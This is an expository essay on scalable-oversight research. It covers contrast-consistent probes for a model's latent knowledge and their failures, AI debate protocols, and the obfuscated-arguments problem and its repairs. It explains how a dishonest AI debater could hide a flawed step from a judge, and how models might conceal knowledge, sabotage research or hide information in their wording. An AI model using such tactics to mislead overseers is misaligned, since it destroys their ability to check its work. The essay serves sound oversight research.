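They searched a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, for a sign of whether a statement is true. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to assign the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The probe never saw the correct answers. It only had to minimise

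(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term pushes the smaller probability towards zero, so that the probe cannot assign 50% to everything.

Burns and colleagues called their method contrast-consistent search. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When they began the prompts with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy did not fall. This could mean that the model still represented correct answers it did not give, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The researchers did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable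 set-up.

A year later, a Google DeepMind group including Shah challenged the method with theorems and experiments. One of its lead members, Vikrant Varma, had entered ARC's contest. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the probe could track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z. Suppose the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then exactly zero, the best possible score. A good score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. But the theorem does not show that training would ever produce such a probe.

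The experiments did show this, at least for the models tested. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and many of the probes learned to tell these words apart instead of telling good reviews from bad. In a more realistic test, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion. In another, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then repeated her wrong answers about companies, although other unsupervised methods mostly got these questions right.

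The result is close to the human simulator in ARC's argument, because a probe meant to detect the model's knowledge instead gave the answers someone else would give. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt agreed. The researchers also knew the right answers, whereas ARC worries about questions whose answers nobody knows.

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features that resemble truth, so that people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They expected more sophisticated methods to run into the same problem, and asked for test cases for comparing them.

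Later researchers took up parts of the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the feature the probe finds need not be knowledge, and adds a step to remove distracting features. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained test models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many of the researchers' techniques helped an auditor guess such secrets. Because the researchers planted the secrets, they could tell whether a technique had found them, which is impossible with knowledge that no person has.

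Unsupervised training has also become more useful. In 2025 *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that it worked about as well as training on human labels. The team included Burns and Leike, who had both moved to Anthropic. They tested it on recognising common misconceptions, checking answers to maths problems and judging how helpful a response is. People can do all three, so the comparison does not cover the cases that worry ARC.

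Researchers were still trying several approaches in 2026. *MechELK* (2026) combines ways of finding, checking and drawing out knowledge inside a network, and reports identifying that knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That could be valuable to a company looking for problems in its models, but a breaker would need only one of the remaining cases to reject the method. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

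*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method tells the model during training how good the oversight is, over a range of quality, and when people use the model, it asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC had discussed very similar proposals after its contest, and objected that the model might learn how judgements of each quality come about, then behave badly when asked for a quality that no real evaluator could produce. Experimenters can test part of this objection by holding back their best evaluators from training and checking whether the model anticipates their judgements, but they cannot run this test with an ideal evaluator.

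### What would decide between the standards

Whether one imagined failure is enough to reject a method depends largely on whether people would notice the failure before it did serious harm. The Atari failure was easy to see because the game kept its own score. Nobody could see the vault AI's failure on camera, so collecting more ratings from people watching the video would not help. A single plausible story carries more weight in the vault example because evidence of the failure might never appear.

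It also matters whether experiments on present models can settle the disputed fact. Before the Banana and Shed experiment, someone could reasonably have dismissed the theorem about probes as a curiosity. The experiment took little effort, and it showed that training can produce the bad probes. Christiano accepts this sort of experimental evidence. His example is showing that models can easily perform some task, since later models probably can too. Showing that a model doesn't deceive anyone is different, because a more capable model may behave differently.

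How much an imagined failure matters also depends on how people intend to use the method. A probe that is right 71% of the time may be worth having if investigators use it only to decide where to look, but it would be a poor reason to give an AI control of a power grid. People could reasonably judge recursive reward modelling leniently when they use it to train a research assistant whose work they check, and by the worst-case standard when it is the only safeguard on a system more capable than they are.

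Critics and builders can work through the failure story in detail, as Christiano did with his atom-by-atom simulation, and count its assumptions. The hidden-error objection to debate assumes fairly little, since people had already constructed the kind of argument it describes.

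## Debate: the argument that an error can be hidden where no one can find it

Debate is meant to let a judge trust the conclusion of an argument far too large to read by watching two strong debaters follow a single branch of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting primes. If the question is how many primes there are below 2^1000, one debater, Alice, gives a total and a separate count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one count must be false too, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob points again, and after 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge has only added pairs of counts and tested one number, but if Bob always points to a false count, Alice can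 win only if her original total was right.

The judge runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's length. If it grows with the cube, a question 1,000 digits long takes a billion steps, which a laptop can do easily. Testing every number below 2^1000 would take about 10^301 steps, which no computer will ever finish, but it would need little memory because the computer could reuse the same space for each number and keep only a running total. The problem therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class that limits memory but not time, and the 2018 theorem applies to it.

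The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and the fastest prime-counting method known in 2018 would have taken him roughly 2^500 steps. Nobody expected real systems to do that. Barnes and Christiano later explained the hope that a trained system would have clever ways of representing a problem, and could show a judge selected parts of those representations without writing out the whole argument.

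The first experiment could not test this hope. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit was in a picture, revealing it one pixel at a time to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. But both programs could see the whole picture, and before each move they tried 10,000 continuations of the game on the judge. With that much information and so short a game, they were close to the unlimited players of the theorem.

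### The trials with people

OpenAI's team held debates between people, in which debaters who understood the physics stood in for capable AI systems and the judges knew much less. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that depend more on understanding than on calculation. The team dropped a question about slinkies because it could not find a good explanation for the behavior seen in videos. Workers hired online as judges were often inattentive, so the team eventually accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

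The first flaw was the evasion that had spoiled the free-form debates. One dishonest debater pretended not to understand a question about ice of varying density, then asked a new question to regain control of the conversation. Under the revised rules, each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's. One dispute went forward to the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

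But once debaters had to defend short claims, they could exploit ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning of "the iceberg" helped defend the claim being challenged. This was hard to point out within the 250-character limit, and a judge who saw only one part of the argument might never notice.

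The solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by "the iceberg", and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks whichever claim they make false, and if they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were too many. Christiano mentioned the problem to a colleague, Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. Since nobody can copy a person, the human trials used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

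Dishonest debaters could also make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression. An honest opponent had to dispute one of the claims, but none of them was false. The team therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round, and let the honest debater pursue that question instead.

Some of the other fixes changed the scoring. To stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same pointless question forever, debaters lost a small part of their score for choosing what to discuss next. An honest debater who was closing in on a lie would win those points back. Another fix changed how probabilities were scored. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins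 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by how strongly the outcome favoured their probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggerator then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders to attack the team's rules in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would play against trained honest debaters, and the judges would have five minutes for the final round. If the rules held up, she expected to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

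### The problem that remained

A further problem had already turned up in a practice debate in which Barnes played both sides. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one would squirt further. She could use this argument as the dishonest debater, and as the honest debater she was fairly sure it was wrong but could not find the mistake.

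She could have answered with the perpetual motion machine, but the judge would then have had to decide which of two whole arguments was stronger, and debate is supposed to spare the judge that comparison. Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

Barnes and Christiano call a long argument "obfuscated" if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. They illustrate this with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is easy, because there are quick tests for whether a number is prime.

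The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one was false could find the factors, which nobody can easily do. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

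Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool anyone for long. The proof is short enough that a mistake in it should be fairly easy to find, so the dishonest debater's failure to name one counts against the complaint. They were more worried by arguments about their own physics puzzles, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For every puzzle they had been studying, it seemed possible to make an argument for the wrong answer that they could not tell apart from an honest one. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every step.

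### Why checking a few steps does not help

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. Letting the honest debater choose where to look doesn't help if the debater is also guessing. The debater can narrow the argument to a single step by splitting it in half about ten times and choosing one half each time, but random choices would lead to the false step only about once in 1,024 attempts.

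An honest argument of the same length always passes all ten checks, and the dishonest one passes them 99% of the time. A judge who started out 50% confident that the argument was honest should therefore be only 50.25% confident after seeing it pass all ten.

If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, the dishonest debater wins nearly every time despite being wrong, so the debate lacks soundness. If the judge instead rejects long arguments whenever an opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere, an honest debater with a long argument loses even when right, so the debate lacks completeness.

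Arguments that can survive a few mistakes are safer than arguments in which every step has to hold. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, ten random checks would find one of those false steps about 65% of the time, and more checks would make finding one nearly certain.

Honest debaters may need such arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 statements before it was half finished. The debaters barely disagreed on the individual statements a judge would have to settle. The widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unrealistic.

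An expert's actual reason for believing something may be short because it uses concepts the lay judge lacks. When the expert restates the reasoning in terms the judge can check, it becomes long and unfamiliar, and the expert may no longer be able to find mistakes in it. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

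The objection also requires that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that a real flaw would have been found, though sometimes the debater may be able to. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her if it avoided energy, since arguments from energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and a judge is usually in that position. One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument was suspicious in this way. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may rest on a feeling they got from solving many problems, and debate is a poor way to justify such feelings.

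### From PSPACE to MA

Cross-examination had seemed to make debate even more powerful in theory. It expanded the class of questions that perfect debaters could settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long but easy to check at each step. This result again assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters also run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a powerful but untrustworthy wizard, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur, who has limited time but can use random numbers, decides whether to accept it. Complexity theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

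If debaters cannot reliably find the false branch, someone has to search enough of the argument to find a flaw. With enough computing power to do that, the debaters can write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read it, so the debate itself adds little. A reader proposed something similar, in which each debater writes a full argument at the start and the other quotes from it. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how debate might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

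Even if debate is limited to MA, it might still let people verify conclusions they could not verify alone, because computers can write and check arguments much longer than any person could read. But people could no longer hope to trust an argument exponentially larger than anything the debaters could examine. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough for this limited form of debate.

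### How conceptual the refutation was

Neither "conceptual" nor "refutation" describes this episode very well. The 2018 theorem is still true, but the step from unlimited debaters to real ones failed. Barnes and Christiano wrote only that the problem "might be an important quantitative limitation" for debate and amplification. The 2018 paper had left open in which settings lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the objection describes settings where lying is not harder.

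"AI safety via debate" had already raised this difficulty in 2018. The paper acknowledges that its theory assumes unlimited computing power and that no practical system can play perfectly. It considers a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, and asks whether one debater could slip in a flawed statement without the other pointing it out. It also discusses simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater could choose events that are each plausible but together almost impossible. For such simulations, it says that practical systems would probably be unable to learn the debate its theorem requires.

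Despite these warnings, the same researchers still had high hopes in early 2020, when they announced the extension to NEXP. That announcement also described Barnes's trouble with the pipes and listed it as the next problem to work on. They gave up the larger hope in December, after running more debates and building examples of their own. By their own account, their only new finding was that a dishonest debater could often create such a situation in ordinary-language debates between people, and that it was hard to distinguish from honest play. They admitted that being limited to MA "might seem rather academic", but thought it had caused serious problems in the trials. This is unusually direct evidence that the trials changed their minds, by persuading them that an obstacle they already knew from theory was common.

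That judgement rested on little evidence, however, as Barnes admitted to Filan. She and Christiano published worked examples but did not count how often obfuscated arguments won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". An AI debater might be better than a person at finding such flaws, or better at hiding them, and debates between people cannot show which.

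### The first responses

Barnes and Christiano published the obfuscated arguments problem on 23 December 2020 and wrote that they had no fix. Their latest rules for AI debaters fixed earlier flaws but did not address this one. They responded by narrowing what they claimed for debate.

For further research, Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. They also suggested looking for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without having it defend that knowledge in a debate. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule by the usual method, the model would report how well it worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on down to a single example. No efficient model would store all that, so its opponent could not identify which half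 to challenge. Christiano had begun to develop an alternative for this kind of knowledge, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation. He and Barnes thought theory or machine learning experiments would be a better way to pursue these questions than more debates between people.

Barnes told Filan the following spring that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". The team thought it had fixed evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but she thought this problem needed a completely different approach.

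Irving reacted more calmly. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Filan asked him what had happened to debate, and he answered that he was still working on it. He mentioned the problem that Barnes and Christiano had not known how to solve, but as one of many uncertainties in a method that nobody had yet fully implemented. He was more definite that the 2018 design had been wrong to keep the human judge silent until the end. He said judges obviously needed to ask questions and state their current views, in case they had misunderstood. At DeepMind he was building parts of a practical system, including a language model that supported its answers with quotations, so that debates could end in facts a person could check.

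None of that work addressed obfuscated arguments. Irving was confident that future models would criticise their own answers, but much less sure what form the debates would take. Two years later, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) reported that natural ways of breaking a debate into smaller questions were still vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

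## Debate: whether the repaired protocols answer the argument

The first repair, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), requires one debater, Alice, to write down every step of her reasoning, although the earlier hope was that most of an argument could stay unwritten. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is right; otherwise Bob wins.

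Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse those. People have to judge whether a flaw is clear, so carrying out the plan by hand would mean asking them about every study. In the debate, Alice predicts what people would say about each study, and a person looks at one only if Bob objects to her prediction.

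If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win with only slightly more work (on the order of T log T), and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. Both results hold even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an impractical amount of work. If Alice is honest, Bob has no false step to point to. If her answer is false, at least one step must also be false, and an honest Bob can find it by checking them all. Neither debater can hide an error, because each step is small enough for a person to judge and both debaters can predict the judgement.

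People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in another version Alice gives the probability that a person would call it flawed, such as three-quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. This works only when small errors in the probabilities cannot change the result much. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a few wrong answers to a survey barely affect the average, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. In their theorem, the number of human judgements grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to such errors.

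### When the steps are shortcuts

The debaters still have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. A model may use a rule of thumb to answer a question in a few steps, while a justification that people could check would be about as long as the model's training data. When an argument is short enough to write down, doubly-efficient debate greatly reduces the work of judging it, but it does not restore the larger hope that Barnes and Christiano gave up in 2020.

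A debate is much shorter if Alice unpacks only the shortcut that Bob disputes, but Bob has to pick the right one. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 shortcuts, and each takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but if Alice lists the shortcuts and unpacks only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. If neither debater knows which shortcut gave a false answer, Bob may have to ask for all of them, and Alice would then have to write the full argument.

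The researchers tried letting Bob test whether Alice could answer the kind of question she claimed to answer. When Alice claims to know that a huge number has no prime factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and give the product to a fresh copy of her. He knows the factors, so he can catch a false answer. The test requires a problem that looks just like the original but whose answer Bob knows. The researchers found a counterexample using a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that Bob cannot produce any such problem. A reader also pointed out that the copy of Alice could just say it didn't know. The researchers conceded that nobody had a usable way to define when two problems were similar enough for that answer to count against her, and promised a different protocol with better properties.

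### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob, the estimator, only has to be suitably unsure of each part of the argument. Similarly, a programmer reviewing one enormous function can be confident that it has bugs without being able to point to any.

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into smaller claims.
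2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. His estimate for one claim can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. The judge checks whether these estimates fit the probability Bob gave the current claim. Alice has said whether that probability was too high, too low or about right. She gains if the estimates disagree with it in the direction she named, and loses if they don't.
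4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins points from Bob if his estimate was wrong in the direction she named. The stakes rise each round by a fixed factor greater than two. With a factor of three, four rounds are worth 1, 3, 9 and 27 points, so the last is worth more than the others combined.

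Suppose Alice lies by splitting a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too high, she is right one time in ten and gains 0.9. The other nine times she loses 0.1. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said his estimate was too low.

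Bob must also avoid contradicting himself. He knows that Alice's main claim is false, but if he gave each of her ten supporting claims an independent 90% chance of being true, he would leave a 35% chance that the main claim was true. He avoids this by making his estimates depend on one another. He gives the first claim 9/10. If it is true, one of the other nine must be false, so he gives the second 8/9, and so on. If the first nine are true, he gives the tenth zero. His estimates leave no chance that all ten are true, so Alice has no inconsistency to expose.

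*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* extends this reasoning to any strategy Alice might use. For each strategy, there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot tell apart from the truth, averaged over the questions she faces, so she gains almost nothing by guessing which way he is wrong. This Bob does not need vastly more computing power than Alice.

The proof builds Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could exploit them, but each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports one such attempt, in which the agents settled into degenerate strategies. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so Alice can use only a fixed, fairly small number.

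A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that in the theory both debaters have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's thoughts, or at least everything she has seen, Irving thinks she should not be able to hide a flaw from him. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds.

### What an honest debater loses

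When Alice is honest, she answers every question correctly and always picks the claim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. If Bob lies, he must eventually either give an accurate estimate that contradicts an earlier one or face the human judge. Because the stakes keep rising, Alice should then win back more than she has lost.

This fails if Bob can spread a large lie over many small errors. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob gives each step an independent 99% chance of being true. His confidence in the conclusion is then only about 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step it would be 90%, and at 98% only 13%. A difference of about one percentage point per step decides the debate, and Alice can gain very little by exposing an error that small.

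Bob can do more damage by insisting that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Each step still gets a probability of 99%, but the conclusion now gets zero. An honest Bob would respond to an obfuscated lie in the same way. The protocol stops the liar from benefiting by making it hard for anyone to win with that kind of argument, including a debater who is right.

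An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. In the 2025 theorem, an argument is stable if, when every estimate for the parts changes by less than some small amount ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than ρε, where ρ is less than one, so that errors shrink as they pass from the parts to the whole.

An argument can meet this condition if its conclusion does not depend on every piece of evidence being sound. Suppose Alice has 101 independent pieces of evidence, and her conclusion is true if most of them are sound. If Bob gives each piece a 90% chance of being sound, the conclusion is practically certain. Even if he lowers every estimate to 60%, the conclusion still has about a 98% chance of being true. The researchers prove that if each human judgement in an argument has enough independent support of this kind, they can make the argument stable by taking majority votes.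 John von Neumann had used a similar idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

The evidence has to be independent, but the protocol doesn't check that it is. If 101 studies all rely on the same faulty dataset, counting their votes won't expose the fault. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether the pieces are independent, and leave the question open.

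The protocol's developers describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. If Alice has no stable argument, she may fail to establish something true, but the protocol still discourages her from lying. Discouraging lies is no longer enough when she uses majority votes to obtain stability, because the votes may support a false conclusion if the evidence is not independent. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent.

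There is a reasonable case for making fragile arguments lose. Scientists who combine many studies often remove one at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds, and they distrust it if it doesn't. An argument made of vague human judgements should arguably meet the same test. The case is much weaker for mathematical proofs, which usually need every step, and for some of the physics puzzles in OpenAI's trials.

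### Barnes's reply

Barnes praised the 2025 mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She called the title of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading". She later added that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post, because her concern had always been completeness. She wanted honest debaters to be able to win with large, fragile arguments that they really understood, and had never disputed that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

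Jacob Pfau, a co-author of AISI's safety case sketch, asked her to explain. He could understand why the new result did not surprise her if she had already seen that the problem concerned only completeness, but he expected it to be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. He also wondered whether she thought Bob, as defined in the theorem, needed too much computation for the result to matter in practice.

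The record supports Barnes's account of her own objection. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could not see how to distinguish "a certain class of obfuscated dishonest arguments from honest arguments". Prover-estimator debate doesn't distinguish them either. It does remove the reward for lying, which improves on the 2018 rules and on any judge who accepts an argument because nobody has found a flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that the 2020 post had discussed the need for stability, and that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. The repair fixed soundness, but completeness now holds only for stable arguments.

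Barnes thought the remaining problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because people and AIs find them hard to construct for most false claims or because most of what debaters know can be supported by a short, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find knowledge that lacked such an argument, such as how to translate when a model has learned two languages without seeing matched examples, but she allowed that these cases might be uncommon. She also thought the honest debaters in her trials might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

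The other hope was a protocol that could detect whether debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematically trained debaters could quickly tell whether a step in the proof about the primality test was correct, but not which claim about the factors was false. A protocol that could detect this difference would allow honest debaters to use many more arguments. Even then, models might have learned things that can't be shown by any argument people can understand.

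Irving agreed with her and wanted more trials with people and more datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Irving added that stability alone was too easy to obtain. A mathematician can rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that has plenty of redundant evidence, but the debaters may be unable to evaluate any of it. He therefore also required the argument to be compact and Alice to know the correct answer to every claim in it.

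### The revised paper and the safety case

The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* kept its original title, though Barnes had expected it to change. Its abstract more cautiously describes mitigating the problem "under certain stability assumptions". The revision also redefines stability and includes a footnote acknowledging an error in the main theorem.

The revised proofs allow for Bob's doubts about different steps to be linked, as when he says that exactly one of 100 steps is false. They also let ρ exceed one, so errors can grow as they pass up the argument. This lets the protocol admit somewhat more fragile arguments, but it weakens the signal for training on them. If the argument has d levels, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks to 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final round's stake, or about one part in 2,000 if errors can double at each of ten levels.

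AISI's 2025 safety case sketch sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the AI through debate and then has to show that an AI that debates well is mostly honest. It can't show this if a dishonest AI could win with obfuscated arguments, so it would need evidence for the sketch's assumption that there are no such arguments.

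Prover-estimator debate would change what the developer has to assume. If Bob is well trained, Alice gains nothing from dishonest arguments, even those with hidden flaws. The developer would instead need evidence that Bob is close to the best opponent Alice could face, that stable arguments exist for the research questions that matter, and, if those arguments rely on majority votes, that their evidence is independent. Alice's average score would provide some of this evidence. If she cannot find stable arguments for claims she understands, her score should fall below a known level, and the developer would learn that the training had not worked. A high score would be much weaker evidence that the training had worked if Bob was weak.

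Even then, the protocol's developers think the safety case has "a lot more holes to fill". One hole is that people make systematic mistakes. A reader asked what would happen if judges always rated gloomy claims as improbable, since Alice, the debater who writes the claims, could exploit this. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of doing what people could do by judging every branch of an argument, so it doesn't help if biased judgements would spoil even that complete evaluation, though some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. Debaters might also hide information in how they word their claims.

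### Theory in 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to the judge's workload and asks how many bits (individual yes-or-no entries) of a debate a judge must read to reach the right answer. If Alice writes out a computation with a million elementary operations and Bob names the one that is wrong, the judge needs about 23 bits: 20 to read which operation Bob named, and three to check it. For everything that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This strengthens the case that debate saves human time, but it does not address obfuscated arguments, because both debaters in this model are all-powerful and Bob can always find the error.

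The October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues addresses them. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but she also answers each part. If Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part for the next round at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

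Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity, which the revised account of prover-estimator debate equates with its own ρ. The value of ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 100 for an argument with 100 necessary steps. If the argument has d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in ρ^d. When ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so running the debate 5,000 times would expose a liar more than 99% of the time. Checking every claim instead would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims.

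This repair is better than the 2025 protocol in several ways. It works on every individual question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Anyone can calculate how Bob should choose, using a standard optimisation method. Bob doesn't have to know which claims are false, so it doesn't matter if Alice knows where the flaw is and he doesn't.

However, it does not cover more kinds of argument, and Li and colleagues prove a limit on any protocol of this type. If the judge and an honest Bob can learn whether claims are true only by asking for human judgements, they need on the order of ρ^d judgements, which is hardly better than reading everything when a fragile argument has several levels. Changing the order of questions or the scoring cannot avoid this requirement.

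The limit does not rule out Barnes's second hope. In the proof, Bob can see the whole argument but has no knowledge of his own about which claims are false. If he could recognise a bad step from long experience, he would have an advantage that the theorem does not cover. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Analysing how human judgement works, instead of only asking for verdicts, would also get round the limit, but they think this implausible because it would be like reading the code behind a person's decisions.

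Li and colleagues also describe a 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi that doesn't use a second debater. One of its two versions works when a computation still gives the right answer after a small fraction of the human judgements change, which is a special case of the same stability condition.

### How to tell whether stable arguments are common

More theory could help if it showed that stable arguments exist under weaker conditions than plentiful independent evidence. It would also have to show that debaters can find these arguments, for the reason Irving gave about algebraic rewriting.

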